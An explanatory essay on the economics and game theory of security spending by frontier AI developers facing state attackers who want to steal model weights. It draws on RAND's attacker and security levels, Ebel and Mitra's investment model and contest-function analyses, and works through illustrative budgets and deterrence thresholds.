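# Security Investment Against States That Will Pay to Steal Frontier AI Models

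## The asset, the attackers and the investment problem

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Only a few companies build such models, and each company owns its model's weights, a very large set of numbers that hold the abilities the model acquired in training. A state that copied the weights could run the model on its own machines without the developer's help. How much the developer should spend to prevent this is a question for the economics of information security, a field that took shape around 2000 and has mostly advised firms about accidents and ordinary crime. States are a harder case because a state may want one particular model for strategic reasons, and may spend more to get it as the model becomes more valuable. The developer's best budget and the state's best budget therefore depend on each other, which makes this a problem for game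 theory, the study of choices by parties who respond to one another.

### Model weights and what a thief gets

During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singled them out for protection because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture,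 meaning the layout of the network, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes a model's weights as amounting to a single computer file, and possession of that file as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. This is about right for using the model but too strong for building the next one, because the file doesn't include the training data or the staff's know-how.

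A developer that serves millions of users keeps identical copies of the weights on many machines, so a thief only has to steal them from the least protected one. However, frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or block.

Once the file is out, the developer cannot get it back. Stolen weights run on any suitable computer without the developer's permission, so the developer cannot disable them the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company changes a stolen password. The developer also cannot watch how the thief uses the model, and the thief can strip out its safeguards. Because the original stays on the developer's machines, the theft may go unnoticed for a long time. Nearly all useful security spending therefore has to come before the theft, or at the latest while the copy is still on its way out.

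### The public record on weight theft

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the files got out through people the developer had given access to.

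The statement about December 2025 now needs a qualification. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into systems of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company found the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, specifies that these were the weights of unfinished models. Outsiders have therefore reached model weights in a documented breach, but the models belonged to customers of a hosting firm. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that investigators attributed the first intrusion to a well-known criminal group with financial motives.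 Public reporting up to early December 2026 contains no confirmed case of a state taking a frontier developer's weights. In September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This copies some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights.

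This may not be very reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them. An insurer would price a risk from its past frequency, but there is no usable frequency here, so the analysis has to start from what the two sides want and can afford.

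### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations rather than actors, so one state can run several classes at once. In an OC1 operation, an amateur spends several days and up to $1,000. In an OC2 operation, a capable professional works alone for several weeks and spends up to $10,000. OC3 to OC5 matter most for frontier weights.

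| Class | RAND's title | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
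| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources |

Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described, so the figures are upper limits. OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but have access to the organisation. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. From OC4 to OC5, staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold, so spending per person rises from $100,000 to $1 million. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations to which such a nation gives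 the highest priority. The $1 billion OC5 budget is for a single operation and comes on top of the tools and access the state already has.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable ones. The wording weakens as the attacker gets stronger, presumably on purpose, because the experts behind the scale agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 operations can do than about the lower classes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the methods behind AI models, reproduces and builds on both sets of definitions.

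The scale lacks the probabilities that an economic argument needs. It defines its levels with words like "likely" and "most", and doesn't estimate the chance of theft that remains once a developer has reached a given level. RAND did estimate success rates for single attack techniques, in bands of 20 percentage points, but it assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. Anyone using the models therefore has to supply their own figure for, say, the chance that an OC5 operation succeeds against an SL4 developer.

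### The problem when the threat is fixed

The following symbols keep the same meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Willingness to pay: the most a state would spend to obtain the weights for certain |
| L | The defender's loss from a successful theft; the private loss falls on the firm, the social loss on everyone |
| y, c | The attacker's effort, and what each unit of it costs the attacker |
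| z, d | The defender's effort, and what each unit of it costs the defender |
| s | Vulnerability: the chance that one attempt succeeds, given the defences in place |

In the ordinary investment problem an attack comes with some chance t, and nothing the defender does can change t. The expected loss is then t × s × L. Defensive effort lowers s and costs d × z, and the firm looks for the z that makes the total as small as possible:

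t × s(z) × L + d × z

The firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by just one dollar. In a hypothetical case, it should spend another $1 million if that would cut the expected loss by $3 million, but not if it would cut the loss by only $400,000.

The best-known treatment of this problem is Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They showed that for two common families of breach function (formulas for how s falls as spending rises), the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. To see where 1/e comes from, call that expected loss M and suppose that s shrinks exponentially with spending, at a rate a per dollar. The rule of the last dollar then gives a best budget of ln(aM)/a, which as a share of M is ln(aM)/(aM). This share peaks at 1/e,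 when aM equals e (about 2.72). It is lower when defences are very effective, because the firm needs to spend little, and when they are weak, because they are not worth buying. For other breach functions, the best budget can exceed this limit. Jan Willemson constructed one in 2006 for which the firm should spend half of its expected loss.

### When the attacker chooses

For frontier weights, the weakest assumption is that the threat, t, is fixed. A storm is the clearest case of a fixed threat, since a sea wall changes the damage but not the weather. Even criminals respond to defences. They want money, which many targets have, so a firm that is better protected than its neighbours can expect some of them to go elsewhere. The Fireworks intrusions fit this pattern. Greig, citing the company's own account, places them in a wave of attacks by groups that hijack access to AI models and resell it,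 and those groups can use one poorly guarded account about as well as another.

A state that wants the leading model's weights has only two or three possible targets, so a company gains little protection from being harder to rob than its competitors. A state can also try again after a failure, and s is only the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With an illustrative s of 5%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. A state can still be deterred if it concludes that the weights are not worth the trouble, which depends on the defences it would have to beat and the size of the prize. So t is no longer a constant, but falls as z rises and increases with G.

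This is enough to invalidate the 37% ceiling, as an illustrative example shows. In it, a developer would lose $1 billion from a theft. With no spending, s is 50%, and every $200 million of spending cuts s by about 63%. If one attack is certain to come, M is $500 million and the best budget is $183 million, just under 37% of M. That budget lowers s to 20%, and the developer's total cost, spending plus remaining expected loss, is $383 million.

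Suppose the attacker is a state with a G of $1 billion, and an attempt costs it $100 million. The attempt is worth making only while s is above 10%. The developer can reduce s to 10% for $322 million, which is less than $383 million. The right budget is therefore about 64% of M, far over the ceiling, because the extra spending removes the attack altogether. If G doubles to $2 billion, the state attacks until s reaches 5%, and reducing s that far would cost the developer $460 million. The developer now does better to return to a budget of $183 million and accept a one-in-five chance of theft. Its best budget has changed only because the weights are worth more to the state, since its own loss and technology are the same as before.

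In the example the state pays a set price for one attempt. More generally it chooses its effort y, and the vulnerability depends on both sides' efforts. For a state that weighs gains by their probability, an attack pays if there is some level of effort at which the expected gain exceeds the cost:

s(y, z) × G > c × y

A developer can deter a state if and only if it can reach a z at which this inequality fails for every y the state might choose. The lowest such z is the deterrence threshold, and d times that z is the price of deterrence.

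L, the loss a theft would cause the developer or the world, does not appear in the inequality, so it does not affect whether the state attacks. It does affect whether anyone will pay for deterrence. A firm that counts only its private loss may refuse to pay for deterrence that would be well worth the money for society as a whole.

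## How an attacker's effort rises and then stops as defences improve

To find the deterrence threshold, a developer needs to know how a state's effort affects its chance of success. A simple assumption is that the state makes several separate attempts and needs only one to succeed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) uses this assumption in a leader–follower game, where the defender commits first and the attacker sees the defences before choosing how much effort to make. In this game, improving a weak defence makes the attacker try harder. Once the defence is fairly good, further improvements make the attacker cut back and eventually stop.

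### From missiles to intrusions

Ebel and Mitra simplified a weapons problem from the early Cold War. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, recalled first meeting a problem of this type at RAND in about 1951. One side distributes anti-missile defences among its cities. The other sees where the defences are and then chooses which cities to target with its missiles. The first side wants to save as much as it can, knowing that the second will pick the most damaging attack available. Danskin thought planners had to assume a well-informed opponent, because weapons systems as large as the American nuclear missile programmes Minuteman and Polaris were impossible to hide.

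Danskin's model has several types of weapon, and each weapon's chance of getting through depends on how many the attacker sends. Ebel and Mitra's model has one type of attempt, with a fixed chance of success. In Danskin's model, both sides measure the outcome by the value of the surviving cities, and the only decision is where to send the missiles. In Ebel and Mitra's, the attacker pays for each attempt and compares the cost with its own gain, G, which can differ from the defender's loss, L. The attacker can therefore decide that the target isn't worth attacking.

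### The attacker's best response

Suppose the state makes y attempts at a cost of c each, and each attempt succeeds with chance s. All of them fail with chance (1 − s)^y, so the state's expected profit is

G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c × y

Here s depends only on the defences, and the square bracket is the overall chance of a breach. An extra attempt helps only if all the others fail, so each one adds less than the one before. The state should keep adding effort until a little more of it brings in only what it costs. Write k for −ln(1 − s), which is close to s when s is small. At the margin, effort brings in G × k × (1 − s)^y per unit. Setting this equal to c gives the state's best effort and the resulting chance of a breach:

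y* = ln(kG/c) / k

chance of a breach = 1 − c/(kG)

The first bit of effort is the most productive. If even that doesn't pay, which is the case when kG is no greater than c, the state should not attack. In terms of vulnerability, the deterrence threshold is

s_P = 1 − e^(−c/G)

The ratio G/c is the number of attempts that would together cost as much as the prize is worth, and when it is large, s_P is roughly c/G. If the weights are worth 1,000 attempts to a state (an illustrative figure), the developer has to hold the chance of success per attempt to about 0.1%. If they are worth ten attempts, the threshold is 9.5%. Comparing the prize with the cost of one whole attempt would give 10%, slightly higher because the model lets the attacker buy fractions of an attempt.

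The table applies these formulas to a prize worth ten attempts, the illustrative value that Ebel and Mitra use in their own graph.

| Vulnerability per attempt (s) | Best number of attempts (y*) | Share of the prize spent | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 | 19% | 93% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 28% | 86% |
| 30% | 3.6 | 36% | 72% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 37% | 63% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 30% | 38% |
| 12% | 1.9 | 19% | 22% |
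| 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The state's effort rises as s falls from 75% to 24%, and then drops to zero. Against a very weak system, the state needs only a couple of tries. As the defences improve, it needs more tries for a good chance of success, and the prize is still worth the expense. Past the peak, each try adds so little to the chance of success that the state saves money by making fewer.

The state's effort peaks at y = (G/c)/e, where it spends 1/e of the prize, or about 37%, and succeeds with chance 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The same 37% appears in Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on the defender's budget because each attempt shrinks the attacker's chance of failing by a constant proportion, just as each dollar of defence in the exponential case shrinks the chance of a breach. The attacker's spending as a share of the prize is therefore the same expression, ln(x)/x, with x = kG/c.

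The attacker's effort peaks when s is about e (2.7) times the deterrence threshold, so a developer whose vulnerability is above that level should expect better security to attract more attempts. In that case, a rising number of attacks is not evidence that the security money is being wasted, because the chance of a breach falls with each row of the table, including the rows where effort is rising.

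Ebel and Mitra compare the hump in the attacker's effort to the US–Soviet arms race, in which one side eventually could not afford to keep up. I would not rely on this comparison, because the curve shows how one attacker would respond to different levels of defence, and no one in the model moves twice.

### All in, some or none

As before, the defender minimises its expected loss plus its spending, but the chance of a breach now depends on the attacker's response:

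L × (chance of a breach) + d × z

Ebel and Mitra take their breach functions from the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied, with v for the value of s before any new spending:

Class I: s = v / (αz + 1)^β

Class II: s = v^(αz + 1)

The constants α and β measure how productive defensive effort is. In Class I, a given effort cuts vulnerability by the same percentage whatever the starting point. In Class II, each additional 1/α of effort multiplies s by v once more. This halves s if v is 50% but cuts it by only a tenth if v is 90%, so a very vulnerable system is very hard to improve. The 37% ceiling holds for both classes when the threat is fixed, so any larger budget in this model comes from the attacker's behaviour, not from an unusual breach function.

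To deter the attacker, the defender must reduce s from v to s_P, and the cost of doing so rises with both v and G. Spending more than this gains the defender nothing, since the attacker has already given up. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) reaches a similar result for physical infrastructure, in which a defender who moves first can deter the attacker completely and never secures a facility beyond its threshold.

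Deciding whether to pay the price is harder here than in the fixed-threat problem because the returns to spending can increase. In the fixed-threat problem they diminish, so the rule of the last dollar leads to the best budget. In the table above, cutting s from 75% to 50% lowers the chance of a breach by only 7 percentage points, because the attacker makes up for much of the improvement with extra attempts. Cutting s from 15% to 9.5% lowers it by 38 points. The next dollar may therefore save less than a dollar even though a much larger sum would pay for itself.

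Ebel and Mitra prove that, for a broad class of breach functions, the best budget is always one of three kinds. "All in" means spending enough to deter attacks, "some" means making a limited improvement and accepting that attacks will continue, and "none" means adding nothing to existing defences. If the starting vulnerability is below a cutoff, "all in" is always best. Above the cutoff, the defender has to compare "all in" with one alternative, either "some" or "none". The best budget jumps when changing conditions switch which of the two options is cheaper.

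The cutoff depends on a ratio that Ebel and Mitra call the effective loss to gain ratio:

R = (L/d) / (G/c)

R is the amount of defensive effort the defender's whole loss would buy, divided by the number of attempts the attacker's whole gain would buy. A high R favours going all in. A frontier developer that counts only its private loss could easily have a low R against a state that values the weights highly and attacks cheaply. Counting the social loss raises R and may change the best choice from none to all in.

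### The $100,000 example

Ebel and Mitra's main example uses illustrative figures: L and G are both $100,000, an attempt costs the attacker $10,000, and a unit of defence costs $1. The breach function is Class II with α = 0.0001, so each $10,000 of defence spending multiplies s by v. In this example, the defender should pay for full deterrence if its starting vulnerability v is below about 0.80, and spend nothing if v is higher.

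Working through the formulas for a starting vulnerability of 0.79, just below the switch, shows why a compromise does badly.

| Budget | Vulnerability per attempt | Attacker's attempts | Chance of a breach | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 1.8 | 94% | $93,600 |
| $26,400, the best budget if exactly one attack were certain | 42% | 3.1 | 82% | $108,300 |
| $89,800, the price of deterrence | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $89,800 |

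The budget that would be right against a fixed threat is the worst of the three. It nearly halves the vulnerability, but the attacker responds by making more attempts, so the chance of a breach falls by only 12 percentage points.

At the switch, deterrence costs about $94,000, or 94% of the possible loss, L. Ebel and Mitra point out that a rational defender may spend almost all of L. The most it would spend is the loss it would expect if it did nothing, which can be very close to L when the attacker is nearly sure to succeed.

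The switch to zero at 0.80 depends largely on the choice of a Class II function. At a starting vulnerability of 0.90, deterrence would cost about $213,000, mainly because Class II makes weak systems so hard to improve. With the same money figures and a Class I function (α = 0.0001, β = 1.1), deterrence never costs more than about $75,000, and all in is best at every starting vulnerability. A developer with weak security therefore can't conclude from the example that it should give up without first knowing whether its own defences respond to money more like Class I or Class II. Weak systems often have some cheap improvements left to make.

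The "some" option appears in a second example, which uses that Class I function with G = $70,000 and c = $3,500. Full deterrence is best up to a starting vulnerability of about 0.65, and spending nothing is best from there to about 0.92. Above that, the defender should spend something, but the formulas give only a few hundred dollars against a possible loss of $100,000, which in practice is hardly different from spending nothing.

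### Other models of the same choice

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) analyse a related game in which an attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw in an AI system. The attacker's chance of winning is its search rate divided by the two sides' combined rate. If the attacker wins, it benefits until the defender repairs the system. The attacker does not search once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold, which rises with the attacker's gain and falls with its search costs.

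In this game too, the attacker's effort rises and then falls as defences improve. With the repair rate held fixed, the formulas imply that the attacker searches hardest when the defender's discovery rate is a quarter of what deterrence requires. The attacker then spends 25% of the prize and wins half the time, compared with 37% and 63% in Ebel and Mitra's model. However, as discovery gets cheaper, the defender's best budget moves smoothly, without a jump, from no extra spending to some, and then to full deterrence. Majumdar and Chavan also find that deterrence may cost more than it is worth. Their second defence, fast repair, is of little use against weight theft, because a repair does not take the file back from the thief.

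Even the initial rise in the attacker's effort depends on the model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the attacker's investment in its capabilities shrinks exponentially as prevention improves. In the numerical example, it falls by 98%, from 4.0 to 0.07, without rising first or reaching zero. A developer should therefore plan for a possible rise, and should be most cautious about the jumps, which appear only in Ebel and Mitra's model.

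### Repeated attempts and attackers who learn

The formula 1 − (1 − s)^y assumes that attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt succeeding. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that this assumption poorly describes today's large automated attacks. Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) repeat the same technique, so against a given target they typically all fail or all succeed. If attempts are perfectly correlated, a second one is pointless. The state then makes one attempt if s × G exceeds c and none otherwise, so the hump in effort disappears.

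Ebel and Mitra's attacker also pays for all its attempts in advance, even if the first one succeeds. This assumption suits missiles launched together better than intrusions, where a state can see the result of one attempt before paying for the next. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attempt worth making once is worth making again after every failure. The state then continues until it succeeds, and its expected spending can approach the full value of the prize instead of stopping at 37% of it.

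These differences hardly affect the deterrence threshold, but they matter a great deal to a developer whose defences fall short of it. For the illustrative prize, worth ten times the cost of an attempt, and a vulnerability of 15%, the chance of a breach is 15% if attempts are perfectly correlated, 38% if the state commits to them in advance, and 100% if it can keep trying for as long as it likes. The threshold is 9.5% or 10% in all three cases. Against a patient state, partial protection mostly delays a breach. The delay can still be valuable, since the developer may detect the intruder or improve its defences, and the weights may go out of date.

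Stronger defences are needed to deter an attacker that learns from its failures. Lohn considers a system with several layers of defence, where a learning attacker has to get past every layer but never has to solve the same one twice. With two layers that each fail 2% of the time, this attacker needs about 98 attempts on average. An attacker whose attempts are independent has to beat both layers in the same attempt, which takes about 2,500 attempts on average. If the prize is worth 2,000 attempts, these defences would deter the independent attacker but not the learning one. Lohn expects that AI may make large-scale attacks more independent, or let attackers learn from their failures.

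Lohn's results are more encouraging for a defender that can detect attempts. In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers, and each layer takes 20 attempts to break. The defender detects 5% of attempts, and each time it removes the attacker and repairs the broken layers. The chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%, and doubling the number of layers reduces it to about one in 100 million. This result assumes that the layers fail independently, which is hard to guarantee when one insider may have access to several.

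### Errors about the prize, and other costs

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, assume that both sides know every value in the model, including s. They suggest that the attacker could estimate s through reconnaissance. Danskin could make the same assumption because missile systems were too large to hide, but a developer's defences are mostly hidden. A defence can discourage the state from attacking only if the state knows about it, though a hidden defence can still stop an attack.

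The defender has to know G and c, and an error can be expensive. Suppose a developer reduces s exactly to the threshold for its estimate of G, but the true G is m times as large. The chance of a breach is then 1 − 1/m. A state that values the weights at twice the estimate will attack with a 50% chance of success, and at four times the estimate the chance is 75%. Overestimating G only wastes some money. In the $100,000 example with a starting vulnerability of 0.5, deterrence costs about $24,000. Preparing for twice the G would add about $10,000, whereas failing to prepare for it would mean an expected loss of $50,000 if G did turn out to be double. A cautious developer should therefore reduce s well below its estimated threshold. Ebel and Mitra add that either side might gain by spreading false estimates of G or L.

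A fall in c has the same effect as a rise in G. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI could take over work now limited by a shortage of skilled human operators, and so allow far more attacks. If this automation halved c, a developer exactly at its old threshold would again face a 50% chance of a breach.

Ebel and Mitra acknowledge that real costs are probably not proportional to effort and may include large fixed costs. A fixed cost for the attacker makes deterrence easier. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful theft is worth $1 billion to the state, each attempt costs $100 million, and preparation costs another $50 million. The preparation cost raises the chance of success per attempt below which the state gives up from 9.5% to 13.3%. At that threshold, the state's effort drops from about 2.5 attempts to none instead of falling gradually to zero. A state that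 already owns its tools and has trained its staff has paid most of these fixed costs, so the developer should not count on them to deter an attack.

Both sides are also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes. A developer that could not survive a theft would rather pay $94,000 for certain than run a 94% risk of losing $100,000, so it would buy deterrence at starting vulnerabilities somewhat above 0.80. A risk-averse attacker would also help the developer, but a government that fears falling behind a rival may accept poor odds. The simplest way to represent such a government is with a higher G.

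### A thief who can be caught

In Ebel and Mitra's model a failed attempt costs the attacker c and nothing else. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, had already included the consequences of getting caught. Their thief finds an unreported flaw in a widely used product and robs one organisation after another until someone discovers the flaw and the manufacturer fixes it. To this thief, knowing how to exploit the flaw is worth

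(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) / chance that a theft exposes the flaw

Security is sufficient when finding and exploiting a new flaw would cost a thief more than the flaw is worth. Suppose each attempted theft has an 80% chance of success, yields $500,000 when it succeeds and carries no risk of punishment. If each attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $4 million to the thief; at 20%, it is worth $2 million. Doubling the chance of exposure therefore halves the incentive, even though it doesn't directly stop any theft. A victim can't protect itself just by making a break-in cost more than the thief would gain from that victim, because the thief can spread the cost over many victims.

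Schechter and Smith ask only whether theft pays, so their thief has no level of effort that could rise before it stops. But their treatment of punishment is easy to add to Ebel and Mitra's model. If the victim has a chance q of tracing an attempt, and the state then suffers a penalty F, the expected cost of each attempt is c + q × F. In the illustrative case of a $1 billion prize and a $100 million attempt, a 20% chance of a $250 million penalty raises the deterrence threshold from 9.5% to 13.9%. Schechter and Smith regarded punishment across borders as the hard part, and a state need not fear arrest or a fine from a foreign court.

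Schechter and Smith treat insiders and competitors separately from thieves with many victims. An insider usually commits one crime against one target, so the defender can compare the loot directly with the cost of breaking in. A competitor also targets a few organisations and gains from their losses. A state that wants a particular developer's weights is in much the same position, although it may want to save a flaw in a common product for use elsewhere, and using the flaw against the developer risks exposing it. Schechter and Smith suggest that the cheapest weaknesses for a competitor to exploit may lie in how one organisation configures and combines its systems and organises its security. Such weaknesses are of little use against anyone else, so the attacker loses almost nothing if the victim discovers them.

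## Contests in which each side answers the other's spending

In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defences alone determine the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the attacker chooses only how many attempts to make. But a state can also make better attempts, for example by hiring more skilled staff or studying the target for longer, which offsets part of the developer's spending. Economists describe this kind of rivalry with a contest function, a formula that calculates the chance of a breach from the two sides' relative effort.

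### The contest function

The simplest useful version is

p = y / (y + θz)

Here p is the chance that the state gets the weights by the end of the contest, however many attempts that takes. As before, y is the attacker's effort and z is the defender's. The relative strength of defence, θ (theta), is the number of units of the attacker's effort that one unit of the defender's offsets. If θ is 1 and the two sides make equal efforts, the chance of a breach is 50%. If θ is 3, the attacker needs three times the defender's effort to have a 50% chance.

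The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this kind of formula in 1980 to study lobbying, in which rivals spend money to win a favour and the losers don't get their money back. *Strategy in contests* (Konrad, 2007) lists litigation, research races, elections, sport and war among its other uses. Kjell Hausken and others applied it to security, where the literature on attackers and defenders is now large. *A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles from about 15 years.

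Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that formulas of this type follow from a short list of requirements. The important one here is that doubling both efforts leaves the odds unchanged. Jack Hirshleifer studied an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the efforts, so going from 10 against 20 to 20 against 40 helps the side that is ahead. There is no public record of states stealing frontier weights, so there is no data to test which form fits better. The results below use the ratio form, and some of them depend on it.

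The value of θ is also unknown. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which would lower θ, but that defenders could eventually reverse this by coordinating. The paper predates the models of 2026 and covers computer systems in general, not the few well-funded companies that hold frontier weights.

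### When both sides choose at once

Suppose that each side sets its budget without seeing the other's. The state wants to maximise p × G − c × y, and the developer wants to minimise p × L + d × z. Each keeps spending until the last dollar brings in just a dollar, which gives one condition for the state and one for the developer:

G × θz / (y + θz)² = c

L × θy / (y + θz)² = d

Dividing the first condition by the second gives

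(c × y) / (d × z) = G / L

The two sides' spending therefore stands in the same ratio as their stakes. Putting this back into the contest function gives the chance of a breach:

p = (G/c) / [(G/c) + θ(L/d)]

The risk p equals 1/(1 + θR), so it depends only on θ and on R, which Ebel and Mitra call the effective loss to gain ratio. The state spends a fraction p(1 − p) of its prize, and the developer spends the same fraction of its possible loss.

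In the simplest case, θ, c and d all equal 1 and both sides have the same stake, V. Each side then spends V/4, and the chance of a breach is 50%. If the state's gain is instead four times the developer's loss, the chance of a breach rises to 80%, and each side spends 16% of its own stake.

If both stakes double, both budgets double and the risk doesn't change. A developer whose security budget grows in step with the value of its models may therefore be no safer, because the state's budget grows too. To lower the risk, the developer has to gain an advantage relative to the state. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) distinguishes between differences in strength and differences in motivation. The two are interchangeable in the formula for p, so doubling θ reduces the risk as much as doubling L would. With G at four times L, doubling θ cuts the chance of a breach from 80% to 67%. Each side also spends more,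 22% of its stake instead of 16%, because the contest is closer.

The state never stays out of this game, because if it did, the developer would do best to spend nothing, and unprotected weights would be worth attacking. Deterrence works only if the state sees the defences before it decides and believes that the developer won't dismantle them once the danger seems to have passed.

### When the defender commits first

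In the leader–follower version the developer chooses z and the state responds. The state's best effort is

y = √(Gθz/c) − θz

as long as θz is below G/c. At or above that level, even the first unit of effort costs more than it brings in, so the state does not attack. The deterrence threshold is therefore z = G/(θc), and the price of deterrence, which we can call P, is

P = dG / (θc)

This price rises in proportion to G, because the state can offset whatever the developer buys. In the $100,000 example of the previous section, doubling G added only about $10,000 to a price of about $24,000, because each extra dollar cut the vulnerability by the same percentage. How steeply the price rises with the value of the weights is one of the main ways these models differ, and it matters more each year if the weights keep gaining value.

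Below the threshold, once the state has made its best response, the chance of a breach is

p = 1 − √(θcz/G)

Because of the square root, early spending reduces risk the most. Spending a quarter of what deterrence costs halves the risk, and spending the other three quarters removes the rest. In Ebel and Mitra's model, by contrast, a modest budget could be nearly useless because the attacker compensates by making more attempts.

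The square root also determines when full deterrence is worth buying. At the threshold, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by only half as much as the average dollar did. The developer should buy that last dollar's worth only if its loss is at least twice the price of deterrence, or in full:

θL/d ≥ 2G/c

A developer that would lose $100 million in a breach and could deter the attack for $75 million does better by spending $33 million and accepting a one-in-three chance of a breach, for a total expected cost of $67 million. In general, when deterrence is not worth buying, the best budget is L²/(4P) and the remaining chance of a breach is 1 − L/(2P), where L is the developer's loss and P is the cost of deterrence.

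The next table uses illustrative figures in millions of dollars, with a loss of 100 and θ, c and d all equal to 1. The last column gives the risk if both sides chose at the same time.

| State's gain (G) | Developer's budget | State's spending | Chance of a breach | Developer's total expected cost | Chance of a breach if both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 40 | 29% |
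| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 | 50% |
| 400 | 6.25 | 43.75 | 87.5% | 93.75 | 80% |

The budget rises with the state's gain, peaks at half of the developer's loss, L, and then falls. Ebel and Mitra's defender, by contrast, could rationally spend 94% of L. The fall is also gradual, with no sudden switch from deterrence to spending nothing. The developer spends less as the weights become more attractive because each dollar achieves less against a more determined state.

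When G is 400, a developer that moves first spends 6.25, compared with 16 if both sides choose at once. It spends less because a larger budget would mostly lead the state to spend more. The state spends 43.75 in response to the smaller budget, compared with 64 when both choose at once. The developer accepts a higher chance of theft, but its expected loss from theft plus its spending is slightly lower, at 93.75 rather than 96. A developer that followed this advice would spend the least on protecting the model the state most wants. The advice is sound only if the developer's own loss is the right one to count.

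In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information* (2025), Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista give the same solution for two rivals who value a prize differently. They credit the original analysis to Bruce Linster in 1993. When the rivals value the prize equally, as in the third row, the order of moves makes no difference.

Deterrence also depends on the shape of the contest function. Some contest functions raise each side's effort to a power. If that power is below 1, the first bit of attacking effort is so productive that a small enough attack is always profitable, whatever the defences. A fixed cost of attacking restores deterrence because tiny attacks then lose money, but a well-equipped state has already paid most of that cost.

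### Not knowing the prize, and choosing when to move

A developer rarely knows what G is. Brookins and colleagues solve the game for a first mover that knows only the range of values its rival might place on the prize, and their method also applies to a developer facing a state. Suppose that L is 100 and that G is equally likely to be 40 or 400. If the developer knew G, it would spend 40 when G is 40 and 6.25 when G is 400. Without that knowledge, its best budget is about 27, which deters neither kind of state. The chance of a breach is then 18% if G is 40 and 74% if G is 400.

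This conflicts with the earlier conclusion that a cautious developer should defend well beyond its estimated threshold. The extra protection was cheap there because the cost of deterrence rose slowly with G. Where that cost rises in proportion to G, defending against the highest plausible G can cost more than the protection is worth to the firm.

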